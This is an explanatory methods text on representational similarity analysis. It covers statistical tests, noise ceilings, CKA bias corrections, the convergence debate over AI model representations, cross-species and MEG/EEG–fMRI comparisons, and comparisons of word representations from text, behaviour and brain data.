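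Four items can be paired in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match cannot have a *p*-value below 1/24, or about 0.04. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) sets the minimum at seven items, which allow 5,040 pairings, though its software requires at least 20. Twenty items have too many pairings to try them all, so researchers use a random sample. If none of 1,000 random pairings scores as high as the true one, *p* is 1/1,001.

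The spread of the shuffled scores shrinks as the number of items grows. *Margin-Regularized Structured Semantic Alignment for Brain-Language Correspondence* (Wang, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared MEG recordings with text embeddings, the vectors that a language model computes for pieces of text. With 15 frequent words from one dataset, the shuffled scores varied widely and the match reached only *p* < 0.05. With the full 7,282-word vocabulary of another dataset, the shuffled scores varied little and *p* was below 0.001. A very small *p*-value may therefore reflect many items rather than a close match. Wang and colleagues had also passed the recordings through a network trained to match the text embeddings, so we should expect some agreement.

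Two systems can easily match better than chance. Pictures that look almost identical are close together in nearly any system, so even very different systems tend to have positively correlated RDMs, and a permutation test does not rule out confounds of this kind. Comparing several models is more informative, but shuffling the labels can't test whether one fits better than another, because it simulates a model unrelated to the brain rather than two models that fit the brain equally well.

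### New people and new items

A significant result from shuffled labels applies only to the people in the study. To generalise to other people, researchers calculate a score for each participant and test whether the average is above zero, often with a *t*-test. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used a test that makes fewer assumptions, which multiplies each participant's data by +1 or −1 at random and repeats this 10,000 times. If there were no effect, positive and negative scores would be equally likely, so flipping the signs shows how large an average could arise by chance.

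These tests do not show whether a result generalises to new items. Suppose two models fit people's brains equally well across all photographs, but a researcher happens to choose 30 photographs that favour the first model. Every participant sees the same 30, so the first model tends to fit each participant's brain better. Recruiting more people makes this advantage look more certain, although it exists only for those photographs.

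Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, simulated this situation with two models that performed equally well on 1,000 items, then drew a smaller set of items for each experiment. Tests that accounted only for variation between people found a difference between the models far more often than the intended 5%. The false-positive rate grew with the number of people and reached 60% with 40 people.

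Not every study needs to generalise to both new items and new subjects. A study of how the brain represents finger movements can include all five fingers, which leaves no new items to generalise to. A study of two monkeys may have too few animals to support conclusions about other monkeys.

The uncertainty due to people is easy to calculate because a model's overall score is an average over people. The uncertainty due to items is harder to calculate because a single item has no RDM, so the score is not an average over items. Schütt and colleagues therefore use the bootstrap, which imitates new experiments by drawing items at random from the original set, with replacement. One sample from the four words might be dog, dog, hammer and saw. The calculation leaves out the distance between dog and itself, which gives no information about either system. The spread of the scores over many samples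 estimates how much the score would change with new items.

To generalise to both, it seems natural to draw people and items at the same time, but this overestimates the uncertainty. Let *P* be the variance due to the choice of people, *I* the variance due to the choice of items, and *N* the variance due to measurement noise. A new experiment would have a variance of *P* + *I* + *N*. Drawing only people gives *P* + *N*, because the noise also differs between people, and drawing only items gives *I* + *N*. Drawing both gives *P* + *I* + 3*N*, which counts the noise three times. Schütt and colleagues combine the three results to cancel the excess:

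corrected variance = 2 × (people only + items only) − both

If *P* is 1, *I* is 4 and *N* is 2, the three bootstraps give 3, 6 and 11. The corrected variance is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7, which is the true total.

In the simulations with 1,000 items, the corrected and uncorrected bootstraps both kept the false-positive rate below 5%, but the uncorrected one was so conservative that it would miss many real differences. In a more realistic test, the researchers turned the activity of one layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, into artificial fMRI data with noise, then tried to identify the layer by comparing the data with every layer. The corrected bootstrap estimated the uncertainty accurately with at least 20 people and 40 items, and a wrong layer significantly outperformed the right one in only 0.3% of simulations. This rate was low partly because the layers differ so much, and more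 similar models would be easier to confuse. Scores also varied more with the choice of images than with the choice of people, so adding images improved the comparison more than adding people.

### Building a noise ceiling

A noise ceiling estimates the score that a perfect model would get against the noisy data of individual people. Nobody knows the perfect model's RDM, so researchers approximate it with an average over participants. They calculate two bounds:

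1. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's RDM with the average RDM of everyone else, then average the results.
2. For the upper bound, they correlate each person's RDM with the average RDM of everyone, including that person, and again average the results.

The lower bound tends to be too low because an average of a limited number of people still contains noise. The upper bound is too high because each person's own noise is part of the average. Before averaging, researchers rank each person's distances for Spearman's correlation or standardise them for Pearson's. The average over everyone then has the highest possible mean correlation with the individuals, so no model can exceed the upper bound.

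Suppose three people rank the six distances between dog, cat, hammer and saw as follows, in the same order of pairs as before:

- Person 1: 1, 5, 6, 3, 4, 2
- Person 2: 2, 6, 5, 4, 3, 1
- Person 3: 1, 3, 5, 4, 6, 2

Correlating each person's ranks with the averaged ranks gives these results:

| | With the average of the others | With the average of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
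| Person 2 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Person 3 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| **Mean** | **0.73** | **0.88** |

The noise ceiling therefore runs from 0.73 to 0.88. According to Nili and colleagues, if a model falls short of the ceiling, a better model is possible. If a model reaches a ceiling that is far below 1, researchers need better data to detect any remaining faults in the model.

The same raw score can be excellent in one dataset and poor in another. If everyone shares one true geometry, noise is independent between people, and each person's RDM correlates at *c* with the truth, then two people's RDMs correlate at *c*² with each other. A perfect model also correlates at *c* with each person's RDM, so its expected score is the square root of the average correlation between two people. The table applies this to a model that scores 0.10 in two invented datasets.

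| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two people | 0.012 | 0.36 |
| Expected score of a perfect model | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Score of 0.10 as a share of this | 91% | 17% |
| Noise ceiling with 20 people | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| Noise ceiling with 200 people | 0.09 to 0.13 | 0.60 |

The model is nearly perfect in dataset A and misses most of the structure in dataset B. With only 20 people, however, the range for the ceiling in dataset A is too wide to show this, because a score of 0.10 could be the best possible or less than half of it. The ceiling can also be low when the measurements are clean but people's geometries differ.

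Researchers use the ceiling in different ways. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* plotted the lower bound beside the models' unadjusted scores. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, divided their RSA scores by the ceiling to make brain regions easier to compare. They did not adjust their predictions of individual voxels in a similar way, because doing so can make it hard to separate the quality of the data from the size of the effect. The same concern applies to RSA. For example, dividing a raw score of 0.05 by a ceiling of 0.06 gives 0.83, but a small error in such a low ceiling would change the result considerably.

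If a study reports no noise ceiling, readers can still accept that two systems are related if the study tested this properly, and they can compare noise-free models scored on the same data with the same formula. But they cannot tell whether a low score reflects a bad model or bad data, or whether a model really fits one brain region better than another. Bavaresco and colleagues, for example, attributed the differences between regions in average voxel-prediction accuracy to different amounts of noise.

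### Why unrelated systems can have a high CKA

When researchers shuffle the labels, Pearson and Spearman correlations between RDMs average zero. CKA does not, and its chance level can be very high when there are few items and many units. If two systems contain independent random numbers, with *n* items and *d* units in each system, their expected linear CKA is approximately

*d* / (*d* + *n*)

For two unrelated systems with random patterns, the chance level of CKA is 0.91 with 100 items and 1,000 units, and 0.09 with 10,000 items. The chance level can be high because random patterns with many units are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each system's table of inner products therefore has large values on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere. CKA includes the diagonal, so the two tables look alike. In real systems the units are correlated, which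 lowers the chance level just as having fewer units would.

Brain recordings often have few items and many units, which can bias ordinary CKA. Murphy and Zylberberg (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed this with fMRI and MEG data from the THINGS project. Shuffling the items barely lowered the ordinary CKA, so most of the score did not depend on how the brain responded to particular pictures. Murphy and Zylberberg recommend debiased CKA, which excludes the diagonal and adjusts the averages accordingly. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that this estimator is still biased when researchers measure only a sample of the units, as they nearly always do with neurons, and proposed one that also corrects for this.

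A more general correction works for any score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the items many times and find a threshold *t* that random pairings exceed only 5% of the time. They then rescale the observed score *s*:

calibrated score = max(0, (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*))

A CKA of 0.95 with a threshold of 0.91 becomes 0.44, as does a CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.10. The results for CKA closely match those of the debiased formula.

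Researchers often report only the best match among all pairs of layers, which creates another bias. If one network has 24 layers and another has 32, there are 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be well above the average. Deeper networks have more pairs, so they have more chances to produce a high score. To correct this bias, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in the same way for every layer, find the best match among the shuffled layers, and repeat. They then compare the real best score with the best scores from the shuffles. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the highest result does not remove the bias.

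### Do independently trained models converge?

These corrections became important in a debate about whether AI models increasingly represent the world in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data, including images and text, converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They gave language models captions from Wikipedia and vision models the matching images, 1,024 pairs in all. Each item's ten nearest neighbours overlapped more between the two kinds of model when the language model was more capable.

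Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 204 pairs of vision and language models. The ratio of units to items ranged from 0.19 to 8. Across that range, the expected CKA for random numbers rises from 0.16 to 0.89. Calibration reduced the correlation between the language models' capability and their CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. It reduced the corresponding correlation for Procrustes from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of that score depends on the number of neighbours and items, not the number of units. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

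*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA covers the whole geometry and depends on the size of the distances, whereas neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items are closest. To separate these differences, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Two models can share many of these links even if the lengths differ. In the same 204 pairs, the calibrated overlap between trees was always significant and generally grew with model size, much like neighbour overlap.

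You et al. then gave each shared neighbour or tree link less weight the more its distance differed between the models. At a setting where a 10% difference reduces the weight to 0.39, the scores kept 39% of their value for neighbours and 35% for trees. At a setting ten times stricter, they kept less than 6%. A stricter setting necessarily lowers the scores, but it also flattened their rise with model size. You et al. therefore see the models converging on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

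Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of both conclusions. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the models shared. The tree overlap therefore mostly repeats the local result. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but this overlap did not clearly increase with model size.

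Shi and colleagues also found that calibration can remove a real trend in CKA. The layers that score highest by chance set the threshold, which rises as the hidden states vary in more independent directions. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibrating the best match over all layers changed the trend with model size from positive (0.68) to negative (−0.85). When they compared language models at a fixed depth, either the middle or the last layer, calibrated CKA still rose with size. Correcting for searching over layers is still necessary, but the missing trend in the best match is not good evidence against global convergence.

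A match can also beat chance when two models share very little. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same 1,024 test items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between vision and language models among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above the chance level of less than one in a million, but more than 99% of the neighbours differ. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections. When the number of neighbours was instead set to the nearest 1% of each collection, the overlap between vision and language models remained stable.

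Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the decline to the larger number of items, because the ten nearest of 15 million are much closer together than the ten nearest of 1,024. Both accounts imply that the original test measured fairly coarse similarity. The same-type pairs remained stable, which suggests that the finer differences between vision and language models are not just noise.

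Koepke and colleagues also used agreement between vision models as a ceiling for agreement between vision and language. On a set of photographs with detailed captions, the vision–language scores reached 83–92% of this ceiling with CKA but only 51–58% with RSA, which gives more weight to fine distinctions. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text does not explain the whole gap. They also tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. The newer models did better on reasoning benchmarks without a matching increase in overlap with vision models, contrary to what the original trend predicted.

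## Matches between species and between recording methods

In 2008, Kriegeskorte and colleagues became the first to compare how monkeys and humans represent the same set of objects. Their study also compared two recording methods, because the monkey data came from electrodes and the human data from a scanner. Later researchers used RSA to combine methods within one species, matching the timing of brain activity measured by MEG or EEG with the locations measured by fMRI.

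### The same 92 pictures in monkeys and humans

The items were colour photographs of single objects on a grey background. They included human and animal faces and bodies, natural objects such as vegetables, and artificial objects. The recordings came from inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing on the underside of the brain. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Monkeys | Humans |
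|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 2 | 4 |
| Response pattern | 674 neurons | 316 voxels |
| Part of IT | Front part, one hemisphere in each monkey | Both hemispheres |
| Time on screen | 105 ms, with no gap between pictures | 300 ms, at least 4 s between onsets |
| Picture size | About 7° of the visual field | 2.9° |
| Task | Look at a fixed point | Report colour changes in a central cross |

The monkey data came from an earlier experiment that recorded one neuron at a time, so each 674-value pattern combines many separate recordings. The value for each neuron is its average firing rate over 140 milliseconds, starting 71 milliseconds after the picture appeared. For the humans, the researchers used separate scanning runs to choose the voxels that responded most strongly to pictures. They used correlation distance for both species. They averaged the human RDMs over people and sessions, and computed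 one monkey RDM from both animals' neurons.

The two RDMs correlated at 0.49, and a test with 10,000 random shuffles of the picture labels gave *p* < 0.0001. The RDMs would agree if both species separated animals from objects, even if the finer details were unrelated, so the researchers repeated the comparison within smaller groups of pictures.

| Pairs of pictures | Correlation between species |
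|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
| Both of humans | 0.66 |
| Both of other animals | 0.35 |
| Both faces, human or animal | 0.31 |
| Both human bodies | 0.53 |
| Both human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Both animal faces | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Both animal bodies | 0.12 (not significant) |

Some of the higher values still reflect categories, because the pictures of humans include both faces and bodies, and the human bodies include both whole bodies and parts such as hands. The correlation of 0.20 among inanimate objects is better evidence of shared detail, but it corresponds to only 4% of the variance. The three non-significant results each come from 12 pictures, so a weak match could have gone undetected. Overall, the two species agree well on broad categories and more weakly on the differences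 within them.

The researchers also tested each picture separately, by correlating its 91 distances to the other pictures in monkeys with the same 91 distances in humans. The correlation was significant for about two-thirds of the pictures. The two least consistent pictures were an eggplant and the back of a human head, the only two that the human participants had described as ambiguous. This test is fairly lenient, because a face can produce a significant correlation just by being close to other faces and far from objects in both species.

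To look for categories without assuming them, the researchers used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each picture in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the most similar response patterns. In both species, the main division was between animate and inanimate things, and faces and bodies formed smaller clusters among the animate ones. A few pictures ended up in unexpected groups, such as the fruit and vegetables, which were grouped with the inanimate objects.

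Human early visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process an image, had no such clusters. The researchers converted each region's distances to percentiles and compared pairs of images that crossed the animate–inanimate boundary with pairs that did not. The average difference was 36 percentile points in IT but about 5 in early visual cortex. Models based on colours, outlines or simple edge detectors did not produce the clusters either, so basic visual resemblance is unlikely to explain them.

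The RDMs of human early visual cortex and human IT correlated at 0.38 despite the regions' visibly different organisation, probably because both partly reflect the shapes of the objects. This makes the correlation of 0.49 between species less impressive than it might seem. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the data for both human regions came from the same scans and may share noise that raises their correlation, while the monkey and human data share no noise.

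### Separating species from recording method

Kriegeskorte and colleagues could not separate the effects of species and recording method, because the two changed together. The match suggests that neither difference removes the main categories, since two large distortions would be unlikely to cancel out. But the remaining disagreement could come from the species, the recording method, noise, or other differences such as the task and picture size. Two monkeys are also too few to show how much monkeys differ from one another.

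One result is harder to attribute to the recording method. Human faces were further apart in human IT than in monkey IT (*p* = 0.009), while monkey and ape faces were further apart in monkey IT, though not significantly (*p* = 0.12). The difference between the two effects was significant (*p* = 0.02). A method that made all faces look more alike would have shifted both groups of faces in the same direction. Each species may therefore distinguish faces of its own kind better, but the researchers treated this as a possibility to investigate in later studies.

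The obvious solution is to record both species with the same method. Braunlich, Duyck and colleagues (2026), in *Translating functional brain activity between humans and monkeys*, recorded fMRI from macaques and humans with the same movies, pictures and tasks. They aligned the responses in space and time instead of comparing RDMs. The order of visual areas was broadly similar in the two species, but higher macaque areas shared more information with lower human areas, especially during movies. Because both species were recorded with fMRI, this mismatch is better evidence of a real species difference than one in the 2008 study would have been.

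The same pictures may mean different things to the two species. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* used 700 photographs of scenes and found a strong match in both early and higher visual areas. But the photographs mostly show human environments, and a monkey raised in a laboratory may never have seen a kitchen or a street. A lower match in regions that represent learned meaning could therefore be due more to the animals' experience than to their species.

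### Combining the timing of MEG with the locations of fMRI

MEG shows precisely when brain activity occurs but only roughly where, and fMRI has the opposite strengths. RSA can combine the two by correlating the MEG RDM for each moment with the fMRI RDM for each brain region. If the MEG RDM at 100 milliseconds correlates highly with a region's RDM, this suggests that the region's distinctions between items were present in the brain at that time.

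Cichy, Pantazis and Oliva first tried this approach, known as fusion, in 2014 on two regions, using the 92 pictures from the monkey study. Mur and Kriegeskorte (2014) note in a commentary that the same 15 people took part in the MEG sessions and later in the fMRI sessions. The match with primary visual cortex peaked 101 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and the match with IT peaked at 132 milliseconds. The MEG data also matched the RDM from the monkeys' neurons, with a peak at 141 milliseconds, so the similarity between species does not depend on using fMRI for the humans. *Similarity-Based Fusion of MEG and fMRI Reveals Spatio-Temporal Dynamics in Human Cortex* (Cichy, Pantazis and Oliva, 2016) extended fusion to the whole visual system.

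The 2016 study reanalysed these data and added a second experiment, in which 15 people saw 118 objects against natural backgrounds. Each object belonged to a different everyday category, and the set had no strong division into groups such as faces and bodies. For MEG, the dissimilarity of two pictures was the accuracy with which a linear classifier could tell them apart using signals from 306 sensors. The researchers chose this measure because a classifier can give less weight to noisy sensors. For fMRI, the dissimilarity was 1 minus the Spearman correlation between the two voxel patterns.

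They computed an fMRI RDM for a small sphere around every voxel, with a radius of four voxels, and correlated each of these RDMs with the MEG RDM for each millisecond. The result is a film of the brain showing where the two methods agree. Agreement began at the back of the brain after 50 to 60 milliseconds in the first experiment and 70 to 80 in the second. It then spread forward along the ventral stream, which runs into the temporal lobe. In the second experiment, the only one to scan the whole brain, it also spread along the dorsal stream into the parietal lobe from about 140 milliseconds. For larger regions, the average peak times were:

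| Region | 92 pictures | 118 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 100 ms | 127 ms |
| Lateral occipital cortex (ventral stream) | 112 ms | 166 ms |
| Ventral occipital cortex (ventral stream) | 120 ms | 166 ms |
| Temporal occipital cortex (ventral stream) | 134 ms | 139 ms |
| Parahippocampal cortex (ventral stream) | 139 ms | 172 ms |
| Three areas of the intraparietal sulcus (dorsal stream) | Not scanned | 172 ms |

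All the later regions peaked significantly later than early visual cortex, except lateral occipital cortex in the first experiment and one of the parietal areas. The order among the later regions is much less certain. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the parahippocampal cortex peak ran from 128 to 285 milliseconds.

These times also do not show when each region first responds. In monkeys, neurons in parietal cortex start responding after 50 to 90 milliseconds but respond most strongly after 100 to 200. Cichy and colleagues therefore believe that fusion mostly tracks the peak of the response in the dorsal stream.

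### Why a shared geometry need not have a shared source

In fusion, all the information about location comes from fMRI and all the timing information from MEG. Suppose two regions have the same geometry, but one is active at 100 milliseconds and the other at 200. The MEG RDM will match both regions at both times, so each will seem to be active twice. Cichy and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it very unlikely, because the brain strongly transforms information from one region to the next.

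Regions can be confused even when their geometries are only partly similar. In the 2008 study, the RDMs of early visual cortex and IT correlated at 0.38. With that correlation, if the MEG signal at some moment comes only from early visual cortex, the MEG RDM will also tend to match IT. If noise reduces the MEG RDM's correlation with early visual cortex to 0.20, its expected correlation with IT is 0.20 × 0.38 = 0.076. With many pictures and participants, even a correlation this small could be statistically significant, although IT contributed nothing to the signal.

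A partial correlation can correct for this. If *r*₁ is the correlation of MEG with IT, *r*₂ that of MEG with early visual cortex, and *r*₃ that between the two regions, the partial correlation is

(*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) / √[(1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²)]

This gives 0 for the example. If MEG instead correlated with IT at 0.15, the result would be 0.08, which is evidence that the MEG signal contains something early visual cortex does not explain. The correction is incomplete when the RDM for early visual cortex is noisy. It also cannot separate two regions with the same geometry, or detect that the signal came from a third region outside the scanned area.

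Before computing the RDMs, some researchers reduce the ambiguity by estimating where in the brain the MEG signals arose. *Visual perception of highly memorable images is mediated by a distributed network* takes this approach and notes that noise in either recording weakens the match, which makes fusion conservative. A significant result is therefore good evidence that the two recordings share some geometry, but it does not prove that the signals came from the same neurons. The lack of a match is only weak evidence that a region was inactive.

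*Data‐Driven EEG‐fMRI Fusion* (Phadikar, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of methods for combining EEG and fMRI, including many that do not use RSA, and found no universal standard for validating them. Recordings from electrodes inside the brain would test their results more directly, but Cichy and colleagues point out that such recordings are scarce for the human parietal lobe.

### EEG and fMRI in the same people and in different people

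Fusion works the same way with EEG, which is cheaper and more widely available than MEG. In *A large-scale MEG and EEG dataset for object recognition in naturalistic scenes* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 30 people who had already taken part in an fMRI experiment returned for MEG, and 19 of them also had EEG. They saw photographs from 1,000 categories. The researchers averaged the responses within each category and across people, so each RDM compared categories and had 499,500 separate entries.

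Both EEG and MEG matched the fMRI data from ventral temporal cortex, the part of the ventral stream that represents objects and faces. EEG was the closer match before 300 milliseconds and MEG after 400. EEG and MEG matched each other less well than either matched fMRI. Zhang and colleagues suggest that EEG and MEG pick up different sources or that both are noisy.

Noise alone could produce this result. If the noise in two recordings is independent, the expected correlation between their RDMs is the product of their correlations with the true geometry. Suppose EEG and MEG each correlate with the true geometry at 0.3, and fMRI does at 0.8. EEG and MEG would then correlate with each other at 0.09, but each would correlate with fMRI at 0.24, even though all three measured the same geometry.

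Using the same people rules out individual differences as an explanation for a mismatch, but participants have already seen the pictures by the later recordings. Zhang and colleagues warn that this familiarity may have affected the EEG and MEG data, which were recorded later. They also averaged across people before computing the RDMs, so their analysis could not show whether a person's EEG matches that person's own fMRI better than someone else's.

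In *Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations*, Robinson, Cocchi and colleagues (2025) analysed fMRI from 40 people and EEG from 45 others. Both groups solved small puzzles similar to Sudoku. The 36 puzzle designs were divided into three levels of complexity, with 12 at each level, according to how many rows and columns a person had to consider together. The fMRI group saw shapes in the grid and the EEG group saw coloured circles, so the match between recordings could not depend on the exact appearance of the symbols.

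Robinson and colleagues compared the brain RDMs with a model RDM in which puzzles of different complexity were further apart. The EEG data reflected complexity between 2.5 and 4.1 seconds after the puzzle appeared, far later than the peaks for recognising objects. The effect was in the alpha and beta rhythms (about 8 to 30 cycles per second). In brain networks associated with reasoning, the complexity model explained more of what EEG and fMRI had in common than a model of mental effort did. This kind of fusion shows which distinction two recordings share, if the researcher has included that distinction among the models.

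Other recent studies use far fewer items. In *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG and fMRI in separate sessions while 13 people imagined ten pictures they had just seen. They found matches between the two recordings in several brain networks, including some outside the visual system. Ten pictures give only 45 distances, so a few unusual pictures could strongly influence these results.

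### How averaging neurons changes the geometry

A voxel pools the responses of many neurons, which can change the distances between items. Suppose four neurons each respond to a different word, and each voxel measures the average of two neighbouring neurons:

| Item | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Voxel A (neurons 1–2) | Voxel B (neurons 3–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
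| cat | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| hammer | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| saw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

In the neurons, the squared distance between every pair of words is 72. In the voxels, it is 0 between the two animals, 0 between the two tools, and 18 between any animal and any tool. Averaging created two clusters that did not exist in the neurons. If neurons 1 and 3 had been neighbours instead, dog and hammer would have had the same voxel pattern.

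Neurons with similar preferences often lie close together, most clearly in the regions that respond to faces. Averaging across neurons could therefore have exaggerated the clusters in the human data from 2008. It is unlikely to explain them completely, because the monkey data had similar clusters without averaging. Removing the voxels in two well-known regions that respond to faces and places also made little difference to the human results.

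If neurons with different preferences are thoroughly mixed, averaging also makes differences in which neurons respond much smaller, while it preserves differences in overall activity. For a pair of items, let μ be the average difference in response across all neurons, and let *s*² be the variance of that difference across neurons. The average squared difference per neuron is μ² + *s*². If each voxel averages *m* randomly chosen neurons, the expected squared difference per voxel is μ² + *s*²/*m*.

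For example, suppose one pair of items has μ = 1 and *s*² = 0, and another has μ = 0 and *s*² = 100. The second pair is 100 times as far apart in the neurons. With 10,000 neurons per voxel, the expected values become 1 and 0.01, so the first pair is 100 times as far apart in the voxels. Subtracting each pattern's average removes μ and leaves values proportional to *s*², so the remaining differences are in the correct proportions. But they are so small that measurement noise can easily hide them.

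The fMRI signal is more complicated than an average of neural activity because it depends on blood flow, which responds slowly and spreads beyond the active neurons. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that voxel patterns may contain finer-grained information than the size of a voxel suggests. EEG and MEG mix signals over much larger areas. MEG is more sensitive to activity in the folds of the cortex, and EEG to activity on the ridges between them.

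Differences between recording methods could make a distinction between objects look stronger in one method than in another. *Representational dynamics of the main dimensions of object space* cites an earlier comparison in which MEG was less sensitive to whether objects were animate than fMRI results had suggested. Its own comparison of EEG and fMRI found no such bias. Models based on faces and bodies, on animal taxonomy, and on animacy explained the EEG and fMRI data to a similar degree.

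A measurement model allows for these distortions by simulating the recording before the comparison. To test a computational model against fMRI, a researcher assigns its units to positions in a simulated piece of cortex, averages the units within each simulated voxel, and adds noise. The RDM of the simulated voxels is the model's prediction. Without the averaging, a model with one unit for each of the four words would predict that all the words are equally far apart. When neighbouring units are averaged, it correctly predicts the two clusters in the voxel data. Schütt and colleagues produced their artificial fMRI data in a similar way.

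Many computational models do not specify where their units would be in the brain. If the units are thoroughly mixed, the researcher can still use the formula above to predict the voxel RDM as a weighted sum of two RDMs, one calculated from the differences in average activity and the other from the remaining differences between patterns. The weights have to come from the data, so the researcher should estimate them with some items and test the prediction on others. The layout of the units needs the same precaution, because a researcher who could choose it after seeing the results could make the four-unit model predict either that dog goes with cat or that dog goes with hammer. A good fit would then be little evidence for the model.

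## Text, behaviour and brain recordings compared on the same items

RSA can compare kinds of data that have even less in common than fMRI and EEG. In December 2024, Hussain and colleagues used it to compare 26 representations of English words: 10 from text, 10 from human behaviour and 6 from what they classed as brain data. More recent studies have compared language models' hidden states with brain recordings from people reading words or looking at pictures.

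### The 26 representations

Each representation is a table with one row per word. All ten text tables contain static vectors, trained on web pages, news, film subtitles or other text with methods such as GloVe and fastText. None contains hidden states from a current language model, so the results for text may not apply to such models.

Five of the ten behaviour tables come from free associations, and three of those use the same Small World of Words responses. The other five tables contain the Lancaster sensorimotor ratings, ratings of 65 aspects of experience, features that people listed for each word, judgments of similarity and relatedness, and an embedding fitted to odd-one-out choices from the THINGS project.

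Of the six brain tables, two come from EEG, two from fMRI and one from single neurons. The sixth contains eye movements during reading, which are not brain recordings. Hussain and colleagues included it because they expected eye movements to reflect visual attention more than judgments of meaning do.

RSA can compare two tables only on the words they share. The researchers first made a base list of about 46,200 words that appeared in at least one set of published norms and in at least one behaviour or brain table. They then compared each pair of tables on the listed words that both contained. The text tables contain between 32,800 and 44,400 of the listed words, the behaviour tables between 534 and 36,900, and the brain tables between 579 and 7,490.

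For each pair of tables, the researchers calculated two matrices of cosines between words and compared them with Spearman's correlation. A comparison on 534 words uses 142,311 pairs of words, while one on 36,900 words uses about 681 million. The mean correlations were:

| | Text | Behaviour | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Behaviour | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Brain | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

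Each value on the diagonal is the mean correlation between different tables of the same type. For example, the 45 pairs of text tables have a mean correlation of 0.41.

### Do the three types of data really differ?

Hussain and colleagues conclude that text, behaviour and brain data contain systematically different information, and that the type of data matters more than the algorithm used to process it. They also found the three tables most similar to each table, which were of the same type 97% of the time for text, 93% for behaviour and 50% for brain data. If type made no difference, we would expect 36%, 36% and 20%. One of the algorithms they applied to word associations resembles those used for text, but its vectors still grouped with the other behaviour tables.

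However, the behaviour tables correlate barely more with one another than with text (0.22 against 0.20). A few closely related tables could produce both this low average and the high share of behaviour neighbours. Three of the 45 behaviour pairs come from the three tables built from the same associations. If those three pairs correlated at 0.8, the other 42 would average only 0.18, below the 0.20 between behaviour and text. The behaviour tables therefore probably do not share a single geometry. A word's associations and its ratings for taste or leg movement measure quite different things.

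The study reports no noise ceiling, so it is unclear how high the correlations between types could have been, but the agreement within each type gives a rough estimate. If all the tables of one type are noisy copies of a single geometry, with independent noise, the square root of their average correlation is the correlation between a typical table and that geometry, as with RDMs from different people. This is √0.41 = 0.64 for text and √0.22 = 0.47 for behaviour. If the two geometries were identical, text and behaviour tables would correlate at 0.64 × 0.47 = 0.30.

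| Comparison | Observed | Expected if the geometries were identical | Observed as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and behaviour | 0.20 | 0.30 | 67% |
| Text and brain | 0.09 | 0.22 | 41% |
| Brain and behaviour | 0.03 | 0.16 | 18% |

All three observed values are below the expected values, which supports the view that the types differ. But the difference between text and behaviour is much smaller than a correlation of 0.20 suggests. The expected values may also be too high, because tables built from the same responses or similar web pages share errors that count as agreement within a type.

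The average correlations suggest that brain data are the most distinct type. They correlate at 0.09 with text and 0.03 with behaviour, while text and behaviour correlate at 0.20. Hussain and colleagues instead describe behaviour as the most distinct, because brain data match text better than they match behaviour.

The comparisons also use different words, which can change the scores. In the four-word example, leaving out either tool raises the Spearman correlation between voxels and ratings from 0.83 to 1, and leaving out either animal lowers it to 0.5. Losing a few words at random from thousands would matter little, but the missing words are not random. The THINGS table covers names of concrete objects, while the Lancaster ratings also cover abstract words, so a difference between concrete and abstract words could raise the correlation in one comparison and be absent from another. Using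 the same words for all 26 tables would solve this, but the list would be very short.

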